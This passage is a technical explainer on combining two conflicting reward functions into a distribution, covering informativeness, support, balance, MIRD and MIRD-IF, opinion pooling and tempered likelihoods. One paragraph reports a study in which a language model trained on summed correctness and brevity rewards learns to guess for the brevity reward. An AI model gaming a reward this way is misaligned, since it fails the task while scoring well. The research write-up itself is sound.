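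Feature-wise combinations don't fill this gap, because none of them leads the agent to choose the $6 flight. The two new ones here, (−1, −1) and (−9, −9), both have r = 1 and lead it to choose the $2 flight.

In a fixed environment, the distribution needs only one ratio from each of the four ranges. A new environment may divide the ranges further. If an airline adds a flight that costs $4 and takes three hours, that flight is the best choice when r is between 1 and 2. The $2 flight used to be the best choice under both r = 0.5 and r = 1.2, but now it is best only under r = 0.5.

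Krasheninnikov and colleagues consider this property especially important for active learning. They left it out of their experiments, which dealt with option value, and they say it still needs a formal definition suited to choosing questions.

### Informativeness about desirable behaviour

To give the agent guidance, Krasheninnikov and colleagues also ask that if both inputs lead to the same behaviour, most reward functions in the distribution lead to it too. They give three formal versions of this property, where F(θ) again denotes the feature expectations of an agent that optimises θ.

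- **Strong:** for each feature i, if Fᵢ(θᴬ) = Fᵢ(θᴮ), then Fᵢ(θ) has the same value for every θ in the support.
- **Medium:** if F(θᴬ) = F(θᴮ) on all features together, then F(θ) = F(θᴬ) for every θ in the support.
- **Weak:** if all the feature-wise combinations lead to the same F, then every θ in the support leads to it as well.

The strong version implies the medium version, which implies the weak one. Krasheninnikov and colleagues consider the strong version especially useful. Two sources will often agree on some aspects of a task, but the researchers expect complete agreement to be uncommon.

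For example, both inputs may lead a household robot to use soap when it washes dishes. If every reward function in the distribution also leads it to use soap, the robot does not need to ask its owners whether to use soap or preserve its ability to do well under reward functions that penalise soap.

### Balance between the two behaviours

The remaining property is that the behaviours of the two inputs should be about equally common when one draws reward functions from the distribution:

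p(F(θ) = F(θᴬ)) ≈ p(F(θ) = F(θᴮ))

This matters because of the penalty on closing off options. Suppose baking a cake uses up the only dough, and making toast with the dough would be worth 1 under every reward function that favours toast. The impact of baking then equals the total probability of those reward functions. If that is 50%, the penalty is 0.5λ, where λ again sets how heavily losses count. If it is 5%, the penalty is 0.05λ, so the agent protects the option of making toast a tenth as strongly.

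Taken literally, the formula holds even if neither behaviour ever occurs. A distribution with all its probability on (−5, −5) in the flight example satisfies it, because both sides are zero. Krasheninnikov and colleagues exclude this case in their explanation, where they require significant weight on both behaviours.

Equal probabilities also don't guarantee equal protection, because the penalty depends on the size of the rewards. Suppose two reward functions each have a probability of 50%, and a cake is worth 0.01 under one while toast is worth 1 under the other. The penalties for losing them are then 0.005λ and 0.5λ, so Armstrong's condition that candidate rewards have comparable scales is needed here too. Equal weight is appropriate only if designers have no reason to trust one source more than the other.

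### When the properties conflict

No distribution can always have all four properties. Suppose an agent has enough flour for one dish. The input weights for cake, toast and pasta are

θᴬ = (3, 0, 1) and θᴮ = (0, 3, 1)

An agent that optimises θᴬ makes cake, and one that optimises θᴮ makes toast. Neither makes pasta, so under strong informativeness no reward function in the support may lead to pasta. But (0, 0, 1) is a feature-wise combination, with its cake weight from θᴮ and its toast weight from θᴬ, and it leads to pasta. The support must therefore both include and exclude it. The weaker form of feature-wise support, which concerns only behaviour, doesn't remove the contradiction, since it still requires some reward function that leads to pasta.

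The conflict affects what the agent should do next. If Alice might want pasta, the agent should leave the flour alone. If only cake and toast are possible, it should make dough, which it can use for either. Krasheninnikov and colleagues test both standards in their toy kitchen environment. Which standard is better depends on how the sources went wrong. The pasta reward is plausible if each source exaggerated Alice's liking for one dish. But if she is undecided between cake and toast, saving the flour delays her meal without any benefit.

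Medium informativeness can also conflict with feature-wise support. This example is not from the paper but follows from its definitions. Alice can have a tray with one cake and one toast, with features (1, 1, 0), or a tray with two servings of pasta, with features (0, 0, 2). With the same weights as before, both inputs give the first tray 3 points and the second tray 2. The first tray is therefore optimal under both inputs, so medium informativeness requires it to be optimal under every reward function in the support. But feature-wise support requires the support to include (0, 0, 1), which gives the first tray 0 points and the second tray 2.

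The weak version never causes this problem, because a uniform distribution over the feature-wise combinations always satisfies it. The support contains only those combinations, so whenever they all lead to the same behaviour, nothing in the support leads to different behaviour.

Strong informativeness can also rule out intermediate trade-offs. Suppose the $1 and $9 flights include a meal, the other two do not, and both inputs give meals a weight of zero. Both inputs lead to a flight with a meal, so strong informativeness requires every reward function in the support to lead to one too. This excludes a reward function with r = 1 and no weight on meals, because it leads to the $2 flight, which has no meal. The inputs agree on a meal only by accident, since neither contains any evidence that Alice wants to eat on the plane.

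The tension between feature-wise support and balance is milder. Suppose one input gives cake a weight of ½, the other gives toast a weight of 1, and all other weights are zero. Of the four combinations, one leads to cake, two lead to toast, and one gives no reason to make either. If all four combinations are equally likely, toast is twice as common as cake. Designers can correct this by giving the cake combination a probability of 40% and the others 20% each, so that cake and toast each have a 40% chance.

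### When both sources agree and are wrong

Informativeness leaves an agent exposed to errors that its sources share, as Krasheninnikov and colleagues acknowledge. Feature-wise support is based on a model in which sources err independently. If they do, and weights can take any value, two sources will almost never report the same wrong value, so when they agree they are almost certainly right. But two programs that learn preferences may share training data or mistaken assumptions about people, so their agreement may be less reliable than the model implies.

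Language models, which designers might use as such sources, make similar mistakes on questions with known answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies.

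*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports an even higher figure, with models that failed a question choosing the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, worse than the best single model at 90.5%. However, at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. Keeping every model's answer would therefore have retained the correct one more often than the vote selected it, but would not have shown which one was correct. These were questions of fact, and errors about people's preferences may not follow the same pattern.

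Disagreement on one feature can also be a reason to doubt agreement on another. Suppose each source has a 90% chance of being sound. A sound source is right about everything, and an unsound one is right about each yes-or-no question half the time. If the two sources agree on a question, the chance that both are wrong is about 0.3%. If they also disagree on another question, at least one must be unsound, and the chance rises to about 2.6%. In the model where errors on each feature are independent, a disagreement about cake would have no bearing on whether the sources are right about soap.

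### Unanimity in opinion pooling

Statisticians and philosophers have long studied a similar problem called opinion pooling, which is how to combine several experts' probabilities into a single set for the group. In *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, Dietrich and List (2014) discuss unanimity preservation, which requires the group to adopt the experts' probabilities if they are all exactly the same. They also mention zero preservation, under which the group assigns zero probability to any event that every expert assigns zero. A weaker condition than either is that the group should be certain of a possible world if every expert is certain of it.

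An input reward resembles an expert who is certain about what the agent should do. If each possible behaviour counts as a world, the weaker condition is essentially medium informativeness. Zero preservation would be stricter than even strong informativeness. It would limit the combined distribution to the two inputs' behaviours, since each input gives probability only to its own. In the flight example, it would exclude the $2 and $6 flights.

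Another common requirement is that the group's probability for an event should depend only on the experts' probabilities for that event. If there are more than two possible worlds, the only rules that satisfy both this requirement and unanimity preservation are weighted averages of the experts' probabilities. *Fusion of Probability Density Functions* (Koliander, El-Laham and colleagues, 2022) proves a version of this for continuous quantities.

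A weighted average applied to two input rewards puts some probability on θᴬ and the rest on θᴮ. This distribution satisfies strong informativeness, and it is balanced if the weights are equal. But it gives no probability to the feature-wise combinations or the intermediate trade-offs, and it is the distribution that led the assistant to misinterpret Alice's choice of flight.

Whether unanimity is a good requirement depends on the evidence behind the opinions. Dietrich and List find it compelling if the experts all have the same information. If they have separate information, the group should often be more confident than any of its members. For example, if two experts start from a probability of 50% and each reach 90% on independent evidence, their combined evidence supports nearly 99%. Multiplicative pooling is the correct way to combine the opinions of experts whose observations are independent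 given the truth, and Koliander and colleagues likewise find that it does not preserve unanimity.

A program that studies Alice's words and one that studies her past choices have different evidence, so by this argument, the agent should be more confident when they agree than either program alone would justify. But that holds only if the models of how Alice speaks and how she chooses are both correct, and the reason for wanting a broad distribution was that at least one might be wrong. The pooling literature supports relying on agreement when the sources are sound, but it doesn't show that an agent's sources meet that condition.

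Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, come closer to the trade-off between informativeness and wide support. In their model, each person holds a set of plausible probabilities, and the group must form its own set. In one of their examples, a reform yields 30 if an event happens and −70 if it does not, so it is worthwhile only if the event's probability is above 0.7. Ann puts the probability between 0.6 and 0.8, so she is undecided. Bob puts it between 0.2 and 0.3, so he would reject the reform.

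Earlier work had required every belief in the group's set to be a weighted average of individual beliefs. A group whose only belief was 0.8 would satisfy this, yet it would adopt a reform that neither member was ready to endorse. Kurata and Nakamura therefore also require that, for every pair of one belief from Ann and one from Bob, the group's set contain some weighted average of the two.

The older condition limits what the group may believe, much as informativeness limits the support, and the new one limits what the group may leave out. An average of Ann's and Bob's beliefs always lies in the range that the older condition allows, so the two conditions are compatible. Feature-wise combinations are different because they can lead to behaviour that no mixture of the inputs' behaviours would produce, such as making pasta when one input leads to making cake and the other to making toast.

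Kurata and Nakamura also discuss spurious unanimity, in which people reach the same conclusion for conflicting reasons. The two trays are a similar case, since both inputs favor the first tray, one for its cake and the other for its toast. If Alice wants neither cake nor toast, both reasons are wrong, and the inputs' agreement is no evidence that she wants the tray.

Unanimity requirements also vary in strength elsewhere in this literature. *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part one* gives three versions of each of its main results, which differ partly in how much unanimity they require. Koliander and colleagues warn against judging a method by the number of properties it has. A rule that copies one expert and ignores the rest satisfies 10 of the 12 axioms they list.

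### A softer form of informativeness

Krasheninnikov and colleagues describe informativeness as a property of most reward functions in the distribution, but their formulas apply to every reward function in the support, so even a very improbable one can violate it. In the earlier Gaussian example, two reports of +10 for cake gave a distribution with a standard deviation of 0.71. The probability that cake has a negative weight is about 10⁻⁴⁵, but the distribution still fails even the weak version of informativeness in a kitchen where a negative weight would stop the agent from baking.

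They therefore call for a softer version, mainly to support active learning. Under Bayes' rule, a reward function with a prior probability of zero stays at zero whatever Alice says. If strong informativeness has removed the pasta reward, she cannot bring it back by asking for pasta.

A weaker version could require at least 99% of the probability, instead of all of it, to be on reward functions that lead to the behaviour on which the inputs agree. The pasta reward could then have a probability of 1%, which would formally remove the conflict with feature-wise support, because support requires only some probability. If Alice gave three answers, each nine times as likely under the pasta reward as under the others, its probability would rise to 88%.

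Option value is harder to protect in this way. If pasta is worth 1 under the pasta reward, the penalty for using up the flour is 0.01λ, compared with 0.25λ when the four feature-wise combinations are equally likely. The agent could still learn that Alice wanted pasta, but by then it might already have turned the flour into dough.

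## Ways to build the distribution, and what is proved of each

Krasheninnikov and colleagues compare seven ways to turn two input rewards into a distribution. Five operate directly on the weights θᴬ and θᴮ. The other two, MIRD and MIRD-IF, start from the behaviour those weights produce in a particular environment.

### Adding the two rewards

The Additive method puts all the probability on a single reward function,

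θ = θᴬ + αθᴮ

where the designers choose α to balance the inputs. Researchers have often combined rewards this way. An agent with this distribution has no uncertainty left, so it has no options to protect and nothing to ask.

Economics supplies an argument for adding, in a theorem from Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. Mongin (1994) gives a compact statement of it. Suppose that every member of a group maximises expected utility, that a planner acting for the group does too, and that the planner is indifferent between two options whenever all the members are. The planner's utility must then be a weighted sum of theirs, plus a constant:

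u = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + b

Krasheninnikov and colleagues draw the related lesson that maximising a fixed weighted sum of utility functions leads to Pareto-optimal outcomes, provided the utility functions are correctly specified. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if no other outcome is better by one utility function without being worse by another.

That condition holds if two people share a kitchen and one wants cake while the other wants toast. But Alice is only one person, and at least one of the rewards is wrong about her, so it is hard to see why the agent should compromise with a mistaken reward. The theorem also doesn't specify the weights, so it doesn't help with α. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) adds that the result fails if the parties have different subjective probabilities. A sum also can't express every sensible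 policy. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) proves that, apart from trivial cases, no single reward function can represent the rule of maximising one reward first and using another only to break ties.

A sum also tends to favour whichever reward is easier to earn. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) analyses a language model that earns one reward for a correct answer and another for a short one. Suppose no response can earn both. A bare guess always earns 1 for brevity, while a real attempt earns 1 for correctness with probability ρ, so guessing has the higher expected total whenever ρ is below 1. The paper proves that an idealised version of GRPO, a common training algorithm for language models, ends up always guessing, wherever it starts. The proof covers any rule for combining the two rewards that treats them alike and scores one success above none.

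In their experiments, the model Qwen3-4B solved 22% of problems in at least one of four attempts when trained on the sum, against 58% when brevity counted only for correct answers. Reducing the weight on brevity delayed the collapse but didn't prevent it, and a weight that was safe for one size of model failed for another. The simple example suggests why, since a real attempt is worthwhile only when ρ exceeds w, the weight on brevity, and ρ varies with the problem and the model. The remedy requires deciding which reward takes priority. Li and colleagues train briefly on each reward alone and choose the one that changes the model's behaviour least. It isn't clear that such a test could show whether Alice's words or her habits are the better guide.

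Differences in scale between rewards cause further problems. Baur and colleagues compared joint inference from several types of feedback with an average of separately learned rewards. In three small grid worlds, on a scale where 100 is close to optimal, the average scored 94, 55 and 47, while joint inference scored 100, 100 and 95. *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (2025) points out that sums can also hide one very bad score behind several good ones.

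### Spreading probability over the weights

With a flat prior and equal noise for both inputs, the Gaussian method gives a normal distribution centred on (θᴬ + θᴮ)/2. Designers who trust one input more can assume less noise for it. If they set the noise standard deviation to 1 for θᴬ and 3 for θᴮ, the centre becomes 0.9θᴬ + 0.1θᴮ.

A normal distribution gives some probability to every region of weights, so this method formally supports all the feature-wise combinations and intermediate trade-offs. This guarantee is weak because the density can be tiny. When the inputs are +10 and −10, the density at either one is e⁻¹⁰⁰ times the density at the peak. Because its support is unlimited, the method also fails every version of informativeness.

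Another option is to mix the inputs in a random proportion:

θ = bθᴬ + (1 − b)θᴮ

The share b comes from a Beta distribution, which produces numbers between 0 and 1. Krasheninnikov and colleagues set both of its shape parameters to 0.5, which makes shares near 0 and 1 the most likely. They prove that if both inputs lead to the same behaviour, so does every mixture. A different behaviour could score higher on a mixture only if it scored higher on at least one input, and the shared behaviour is already the best under both. This property is medium informativeness, and the Additive method has it for the same reason.

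These mixtures leave out many reward functions. With inputs (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), the first two weights always sum to 1, so the feature-wise combination (0, 0, 1) never appears. The mixtures also miss some intermediate trade-offs because b fixes all the ratios at once. For example, with inputs (3, 1, 1) and (1, 3, 1), the first two weights always sum to 4, which excludes (2.5, 2.5, 1) even though its ratios all lie between those of the inputs.

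Balance is only approximate. Suppose one input gives cake a weight of 0.1, the other gives toast a weight of 1, and all other weights are zero. Cake wins only if 0.1b > 1 − b, or b > 10/11. With shape parameters of 0.5, that happens about 20% of the time.

Mixing all the feature-wise combinations, instead of only the two inputs, gives wider support:

θ = b₁θ₁ + b₂θ₂ + … + b_Nθ_N

Here θ₁ to θ_N are the N feature-wise combinations, and the shares come from a Dirichlet distribution, which generalises the Beta distribution to more than two shares. The combinations are the corners of a box, with the inputs at opposite corners. Their mixtures fill the whole box, including (2.5, 2.5, 1) in the example above, whereas mixtures of the inputs alone lie on the diagonal between them. The same proof as before establishes weak informativeness: if all the corners lead to the same behaviour, so does every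 point in the box.

However, the width of the distribution depends on the number of combinations. If the shape parameters stay at 0.5 and the inputs disagree on two weights, each of those weights is equally likely to fall anywhere between its two reported values. If they disagree on ten, the many random shares average out, and each weight has a 95% chance of differing from the midpoint by no more than about 4% of the gap between the reports. The distribution is then close to a single point at the average of the inputs, so designers would have to reduce the parameters as the number of disagreements grew.

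As the parameters approach zero, nearly all the share goes to one combination at a time, which gives the uniform points method. This method supports every feature-wise combination, each with the same probability, but gives no probability to the intermediate trade-offs.

### How averaging weights can lose an agreement

Krasheninnikov and colleagues use a small problem to show what can go wrong when an agent averages weights. An agent moves once to one of three states and stays there. The inputs are θᴬ = (1, 0, 0) and θᴮ = (0, 1, 0). Let the third state have features (0.9, 0.9, 0). The reward per step is then as follows:

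| State | Features | Under θᴬ | Under θᴮ | Under the average (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | (1, 0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Second | (0, 1, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Third | (0.9, 0.9, 0) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The inputs lead to the first and second states, which both have the third feature, but the average leads to the third state, which lacks it. Suppose the states are meals and the third feature means that a meal is nut-free. Both inputs then lead to a nut-free meal, but the Additive method with α = 1 leads to a meal with nuts. So does any random mixture with b between 0.1 and 0.9, which is 59% of them when the shape parameters are 0.5. The third state's first two features don't have to be exactly 0.9 for this to happen, since that state scores highest under the average whenever they are equal and above 0.5.

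Whether this is a mistake depends on why the inputs agree. Neither gives nuts any weight, so the agreement may be an accident, as it was with the meals on the flights. If the two inputs were the correct preferences of two different people, the third state would be a good compromise. But if designers tried out each reward and were satisfied with what the agent did, then everything they approved was free of nuts, which is some evidence that outcomes should stay free of nuts. Inverse reward design relies on this kind of reasoning, and MIRD applies it to two rewards.

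### MIRD step by step

MIRD assumes that each input produces nearly optimal behaviour for some task, but that the tasks may differ. To draw one reward function from the distribution, it goes through these steps:

1. Draw a share b from a Beta distribution.
2. Simulate a set of trajectories. For each one, choose θᴬ with probability b and θᴮ otherwise, and let a noisily rational agent act on the chosen reward.
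3. Fit a single reward function to the whole set with maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning. This algorithm looks for weights under which a noisily rational agent would produce the same average features as the trajectories.

Repeating the procedure with a new b each time builds up the distribution.

Suppose the agent can make either a cake or toast, and seven of ten simulated trajectories make cake. With k = 1, the fitted reward values cake about 0.85 more than toast, because that difference leads a noisily rational agent to make cake 70% of the time. If the shape parameters are 0.5, all ten trajectories come from θᴬ about 18% of the time, and from θᴮ equally often. Roughly a third of the sampled rewards therefore reproduce the behaviour of one input reward, and the rest lead to behaviour in between.

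### What Theorem 1 guarantees and what it excludes

The main result about MIRD, Theorem 1, holds for every reward function θ in its distribution:

F(θ) = aF(θᴬ) + (1 − a)F(θᴮ), for some a between 0 and 1

The proof starts with a set of trajectories in which a share a comes from θᴬ. Their average features equal the right-hand side, provided there are enough trajectories for the averages to equal the expected values. Maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning then finds a reward function that matches those averages. The theorem concerns a noisily rational agent with the same k as in the fit, but a large enough k makes such an agent arbitrarily close to an exact maximiser.

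Strong informativeness follows because the weighted average of two equal values is that same value. If both inputs lead a robot to use soap, the soap feature is 1 in F(θᴬ), in F(θᴮ), and in every weighted average of them. In the three-state example, every set of trajectories consists of nut-free meals. A reward fitted to such a set must keep a noisily rational agent out of the third state, even if that means giving the third feature a weight that neither input gave it. Balance holds because, with equal shape parameters, MIRD is as likely to draw any given share of θᴬ as the same share of θᴮ.

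The theorem also shows why MIRD cannot have wider support. If one input leads to cake and the other to toast, no average of the two produces pasta, so no reward in the distribution leads to pasta, even if pasta is one of the feature-wise combinations. For the same reason, MIRD generally misses some intermediate trade-offs when the inputs disagree on more than one feature.

Matching behaviour doesn't ensure a sensible reward function, as the flight example shows. An agent following one input reward takes the $1, nine-hour flight, and an agent following the other takes the $9, one-hour flight. If the simulated trips are split evenly between these two flights, the fitted reward has to make both equally attractive and the two flights in the middle unattractive. Dollars and hours add up to 10 for each outer flight but only 7 and 8 for the middle ones, so the reward has to favour larger totals.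 One such reward is (2, 2), which gives the agent 2 for every dollar it spends and every hour in the air. With k = 1, a noisily rational agent then takes one of the outer flights 99% of the time, much as Theorem 1 requires. But if an airline added a $20 flight lasting 20 hours, the agent would choose it. This is a strong reason not to use a MIRD distribution in a new environment.

### Theorem 2 and the mean of the distribution

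By Theorem 2, optimising any reward sampled from the MIRD distribution is no worse, under the true reward θ*, than optimising the worse of the two input rewards. Suppose that, under θ*, the behaviour from θᴬ is worth 10 and the behaviour from θᴮ is worth 2. By Theorem 1, any reward in the distribution leads to behaviour worth 10a + 2(1 − a) for some a between 0 and 1, which is never below 2. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call this the best possible bound, since an agent that picked one of the inputs at random could do just as badly. The bound does not rule out disastrous behaviour when both inputs lead to it.

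However, an agent that maximises expected reward follows the mean of the distribution, not a single sampled reward, and MIRD may never produce that mean. Theorem 2 does not cover this case.

Many reward functions fit the same trajectories, and the theorems do not determine which one the fitting step returns. In the three-state example, suppose it returned (100, 0, 0) after ten visits to the first state and (0, 100, 0) after ten visits to the second. Both fit almost perfectly, because a noisily rational agent with either reward would almost never enter the third state. But their mean, (50, 50, 0), gives 50 for each of the first two states and 90 for the third. If θ* values only the absence of nuts, an agent that optimizes either sampled reward earns 1 per step under θ*, while an agent that optimizes the mean earns 0.

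A prior that favours small weights would prevent this particular failure. The fitted rewards would then give the third feature a positive weight, and their mean would keep the agent out of the third state. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) offers another way to settle the choice, deriving formulas for the average of all the rewards that fit a behaviour. Neither approach extends Theorem 2 to the mean in general. The guarantee would hold if an agent drew one reward at random and followed it throughout, but such an agent would ignore its uncertainty and have no reason to protect its options.

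### MIRD-IF and the properties compared

MIRD-IF, where IF stands for independent features, differs from MIRD only in drawing the reward for each simulated trajectory from all the feature-wise combinations of the two input rewards, not just from the inputs themselves. The proportions of the combinations are drawn from a Dirichlet distribution. The agent may then make pasta in some of the trajectories, and some of the fitted rewards will lead it to make pasta too. The sampled behaviours are now averages of the behaviours from all the combinations, so MIRD-IF has only weak informativeness.

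Krasheninnikov and colleagues rate the methods as follows. The second column gives the strongest version of informativeness that each one has.

| Method | Informativeness | Support on feature-wise combinations | Support on intermediate trade-offs | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | Medium | No | No | No |
| Gaussian | None | Yes | Yes | No |
| Mixtures of the inputs | Medium | No | No | Roughly |
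| Mixtures of the feature-wise combinations | Weak | Yes | Yes | Roughly |
| Uniform points | Weak | Yes | No | Yes |
| MIRD | Strong | No | No | Yes |
| MIRD-IF | Weak | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Some of these ratings are too high. Uniform points and MIRD-IF are not always balanced. In the earlier example, where one input rewards only cake and the other only toast, toast can be twice as common as cake among the feature-wise combinations. MIRD-IF also supports the feature-wise combinations only in the weaker sense that its rewards lead to the same behaviours, which may not be enough in a new environment.

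No method combines medium or strong informativeness with support on the feature-wise combinations. These properties conflict in the kitchen and tray examples, so no algorithm can have both in every environment. Krasheninnikov and colleagues recommend MIRD when the agent has to act on the distribution, and MIRD-IF when giving the true reward some probability matters more.

### What the methods cost

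Most of these methods can produce a reward function almost instantly. For uniform points, a program just flips a coin for each disputed feature. MIRD, however, needs a full run of inverse reinforcement learning for every sample, and each run solves a planning problem each time it adjusts the weights. If a run took 200 adjustments, drawing 100 samples would require solving about 20,000 planning problems. That is manageable in a toy kitchen, but Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that the computation could be prohibitive in realistic environments, where the agent doesn't know the dynamics and can't list all the states.

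With d disputed features there are 2ᵈ feature-wise combinations, about a million for 20 features and a billion for 30. Any method that assigns a random share to each combination therefore soon becomes impractical. Settling each feature by a coin flip avoids listing the combinations, but a modest sample of rewards will miss most of them, and the agent can protect only the options represented in its sample.

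Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest training a neural network to represent the distribution. Baur and colleagues later did something similar for the product of likelihoods. Their method took about 5 seconds per grid world, against about 155 seconds for a standard sampling method, with comparable or better performance. However, it multiplies the likelihoods from all sources, so it does not widen the distribution when the sources conflict.

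### Assuming that people make larger errors

Designers can also widen a distribution while still using Bayes' rule, by assuming that the evidence is less reliable. In inverse reward design, they would lower β, the designer's assumed skill. A lower β makes mistakes more likely under every candidate reward function, so each written reward rules out less. Ratner and colleagues also use β when they multiply the likelihoods of several written rewards.

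Suppose a designer can write a reward that leads to cake or one that leads to toast. Three candidates for the true reward are equally likely beforehand. One values cake 1 point above toast, one values toast 1 point above cake, and one is indifferent. Two designers work separately, and one writes the cake reward while the other writes the toast reward. The probability of this under either of the first two candidates is

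1/(1 + e^(−β)) · 1/(1 + e^β)

Under the indifferent candidate, the probability is ½ · ½ = ¼. With β = 5, the indifferent candidate is about 38 times as likely as either of the others. This is another form of the false compromise that the Gaussian method produced. With β = 1, it is only 1.3 times as likely, so the agent continues to consider all three candidates.

But the agent also learns less when the designers agree. If both write the cake reward, the probability of the candidate that favours cake rises to 80% with β = 5, but only to 62% with β = 1. Normalising the likelihood also takes a lot of computation, because a program has to consider every reward the designer might have written and plan the robot's behaviour under each one. Ratner and colleagues approximate this with a random sample of rewards.

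Tempering has a similar effect. It raises the likelihood to a power η between 0 and 1:

p(θ* | evidence) ∝ p(θ*) · p(evidence | θ*)^η

According to *Calibrating generalized predictive distributions* (2021), the power η roughly controls the spread of the result. For the Gaussian reports of +10 and −10, it divides the variance by η. A power of 0.1 raises the standard deviation from 0.71 to 2.2, but both reports are still more than four standard deviations from the mean. A power of 0.02 raises it to 5. As with assuming more noise, the spread is the same whether the reports agree or conflict.

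Designers may instead temper only the source they trust less. *Combining experimental and observational data through a power likelihood* (2023) does this for medical and other data where a controlled experiment is more reliable than observation. In the Gaussian example, applying a power of 0.1 to only the report of −10 gives a mean of 8.2 and a standard deviation of 0.95. The agent is then fairly certain of a value close to the trusted report. That is reasonable if the designers are right about which source to trust, but it does not give the agent a broad distribution.

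Tempering belongs to a wider approach called generalised Bayes. In *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*, Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2013) replace the likelihood with a loss, a measure of how badly each candidate fits the evidence. Designers would then need only a score for how poorly a reward matches what Alice said, not a full model of how her wishes turn into words. Ordinary Bayesian updating is the special case in which the loss is the negative logarithm of the true likelihood.

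The result is hard to interpret. *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?* (2026) concludes that updating with a loss is in general a way of choosing randomised decisions, and revises beliefs only when the loss is logarithmic. But an agent that calculates the value of asking Alice needs probabilities it can treat as beliefs. The power is also hard to choose. *Diagnosing model misspecification and performing generalized Bayes' updates via probabilistic classifiers* (2019) describes methods that make a smaller update when the distribution is at risk of becoming too narrow. These methods would have little data to use if the only evidence were two conflicting rewards.

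Researchers can also set a limit on how far from optimal each source may be, instead of using probabilities. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, keep only the rewards under which every demonstrator's behaviour is within ε of optimal. They prove that adding demonstrators never enlarges this set, and that under certain conditions the set comes close to the one a perfect demonstrator would give.

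Their guarantees hold only if every declared ε is large enough to include the true reward. Suppose cake and toast have non-negative weights that add up to 1, and one demonstrator makes cake while another makes toast. If ε is 0.2 for both, the weights can differ by at most 0.2. If ε is 0, only equal weights remain, and the agent again concludes that Alice doesn't care. If ε is 1, nothing is excluded. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) also keeps the full set of rewards that fit the feedback, and proposes that the agent choose whatever does best under the worst reward in that set.

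### Estimating whether any candidate fits

All these adjustments require someone to judge the size of the errors beforehand. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) have the robot estimate it instead. The robot keeps a joint distribution over the weights θ and the rationality parameter β, which it updates after each demonstration or correction. A high β becomes likely for a θ that explains what the person did, but if no θ explains it, the person looks almost random under every candidate and low values of β become likely throughout. The researchers restrict θ to unit vectors because doubling all the weights has the same effect as doubling β.

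They illustrate this with a robot arm that moves cups from a shelf to a table. The robot considers three features: the efficiency of the motion, the cup's distance from the table, and the cup's distance from a laptop. After a perfect simulated demonstration of keeping the cup low, the distribution concentrated on the correct weights and the highest β. A real person's demonstration of the same thing was noisier, but the robot still identified the correct weights, with a somewhat lower β. In another simulation, the demonstration kept the cup away from the person's body, but distance from the body was not one of the robot's features. The distribution then spread almost evenly over all the weights, at the lowest values of β.

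In effect, the robot reverts to its prior when it can't explain the person's actions. If β is zero, those actions are equally likely under every θ, so they provide no information about it. The robot can also raise a flag if the most likely β is below some threshold for every θ. It might then stop and ask for clarification, or disregard the correction and carry on.

This makes the width of the distribution depend on whether the evidence is consistent, unlike a fixed β or a fixed power. In the example of the two designers, suppose β is equally likely beforehand to be 0, 1 or 5. Under the candidate that favours cake, two cake rewards raise the probability of β = 5 to 56%, while one cake reward and one toast reward lower it to 1.5% and make β = 0 the most likely value. The agent can therefore learn a lot from sources that agree and stay uncertain when they conflict.

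But returning to the prior may make the distribution too broad. Alice's words and habits both suggest that she wants either cake or toast. A distribution that returns to the prior discards that information, while MIRD keeps it. An agent with a broad enough prior might again consider rewards that penalise food.

Bobu and colleagues point out that the method can also mistake a missing feature for slight noise, because the robot may be able to explain an input fairly well even when the person wants something outside its set of candidates. This happens more often when the set is richer, and only a lot more human input can expose the mistake. Their experiments covered only motion planning with a few features. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) builds on related work that identifies which features a person's teaching has left underspecified. Its robot uses that information to choose pairs of trajectories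 for the person to compare, instead of waiting for more demonstrations.

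## Measuring the trade-off, and the results in a toy kitchen

To compare these methods, researchers need to measure how much caution a distribution produces and how much guidance it gives. Krasheninnikov and colleagues compared their seven methods in a simulated kitchen but did not use a common score. For each test, they decided what the agent should do and checked which methods led it to do that.

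### Measuring caution

One measure of caution is the probability that the distribution gives to the intended reward, or to rewards that lead to the same behaviour. In the kitchen with enough flour for one dish, the two input rewards give cake, toast and pasta weights of (3, 0, 1) and (0, 3, 1). If Alice wants only pasta, the uniform points method gives her reward a probability of 25%, while MIRD gives no probability to any reward that leads to pasta. Researchers can calculate this measure only in simulations, where they choose the intended reward themselves.

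Another measure is the worst true return over the support. This is what the agent would earn, under the intended reward, by optimising the least suitable candidate in its distribution. Theorem 2 bounds this return for MIRD. Adding a candidate can lower the worst return but never raise it, so this measure favours narrow distributions. Suppose Alice values cake and toast at 1 each and pasta at 0. Every reward in the MIRD distribution then leads to a dish worth 1, but uniform points includes a reward that leads to pasta, so its worst return is 0.

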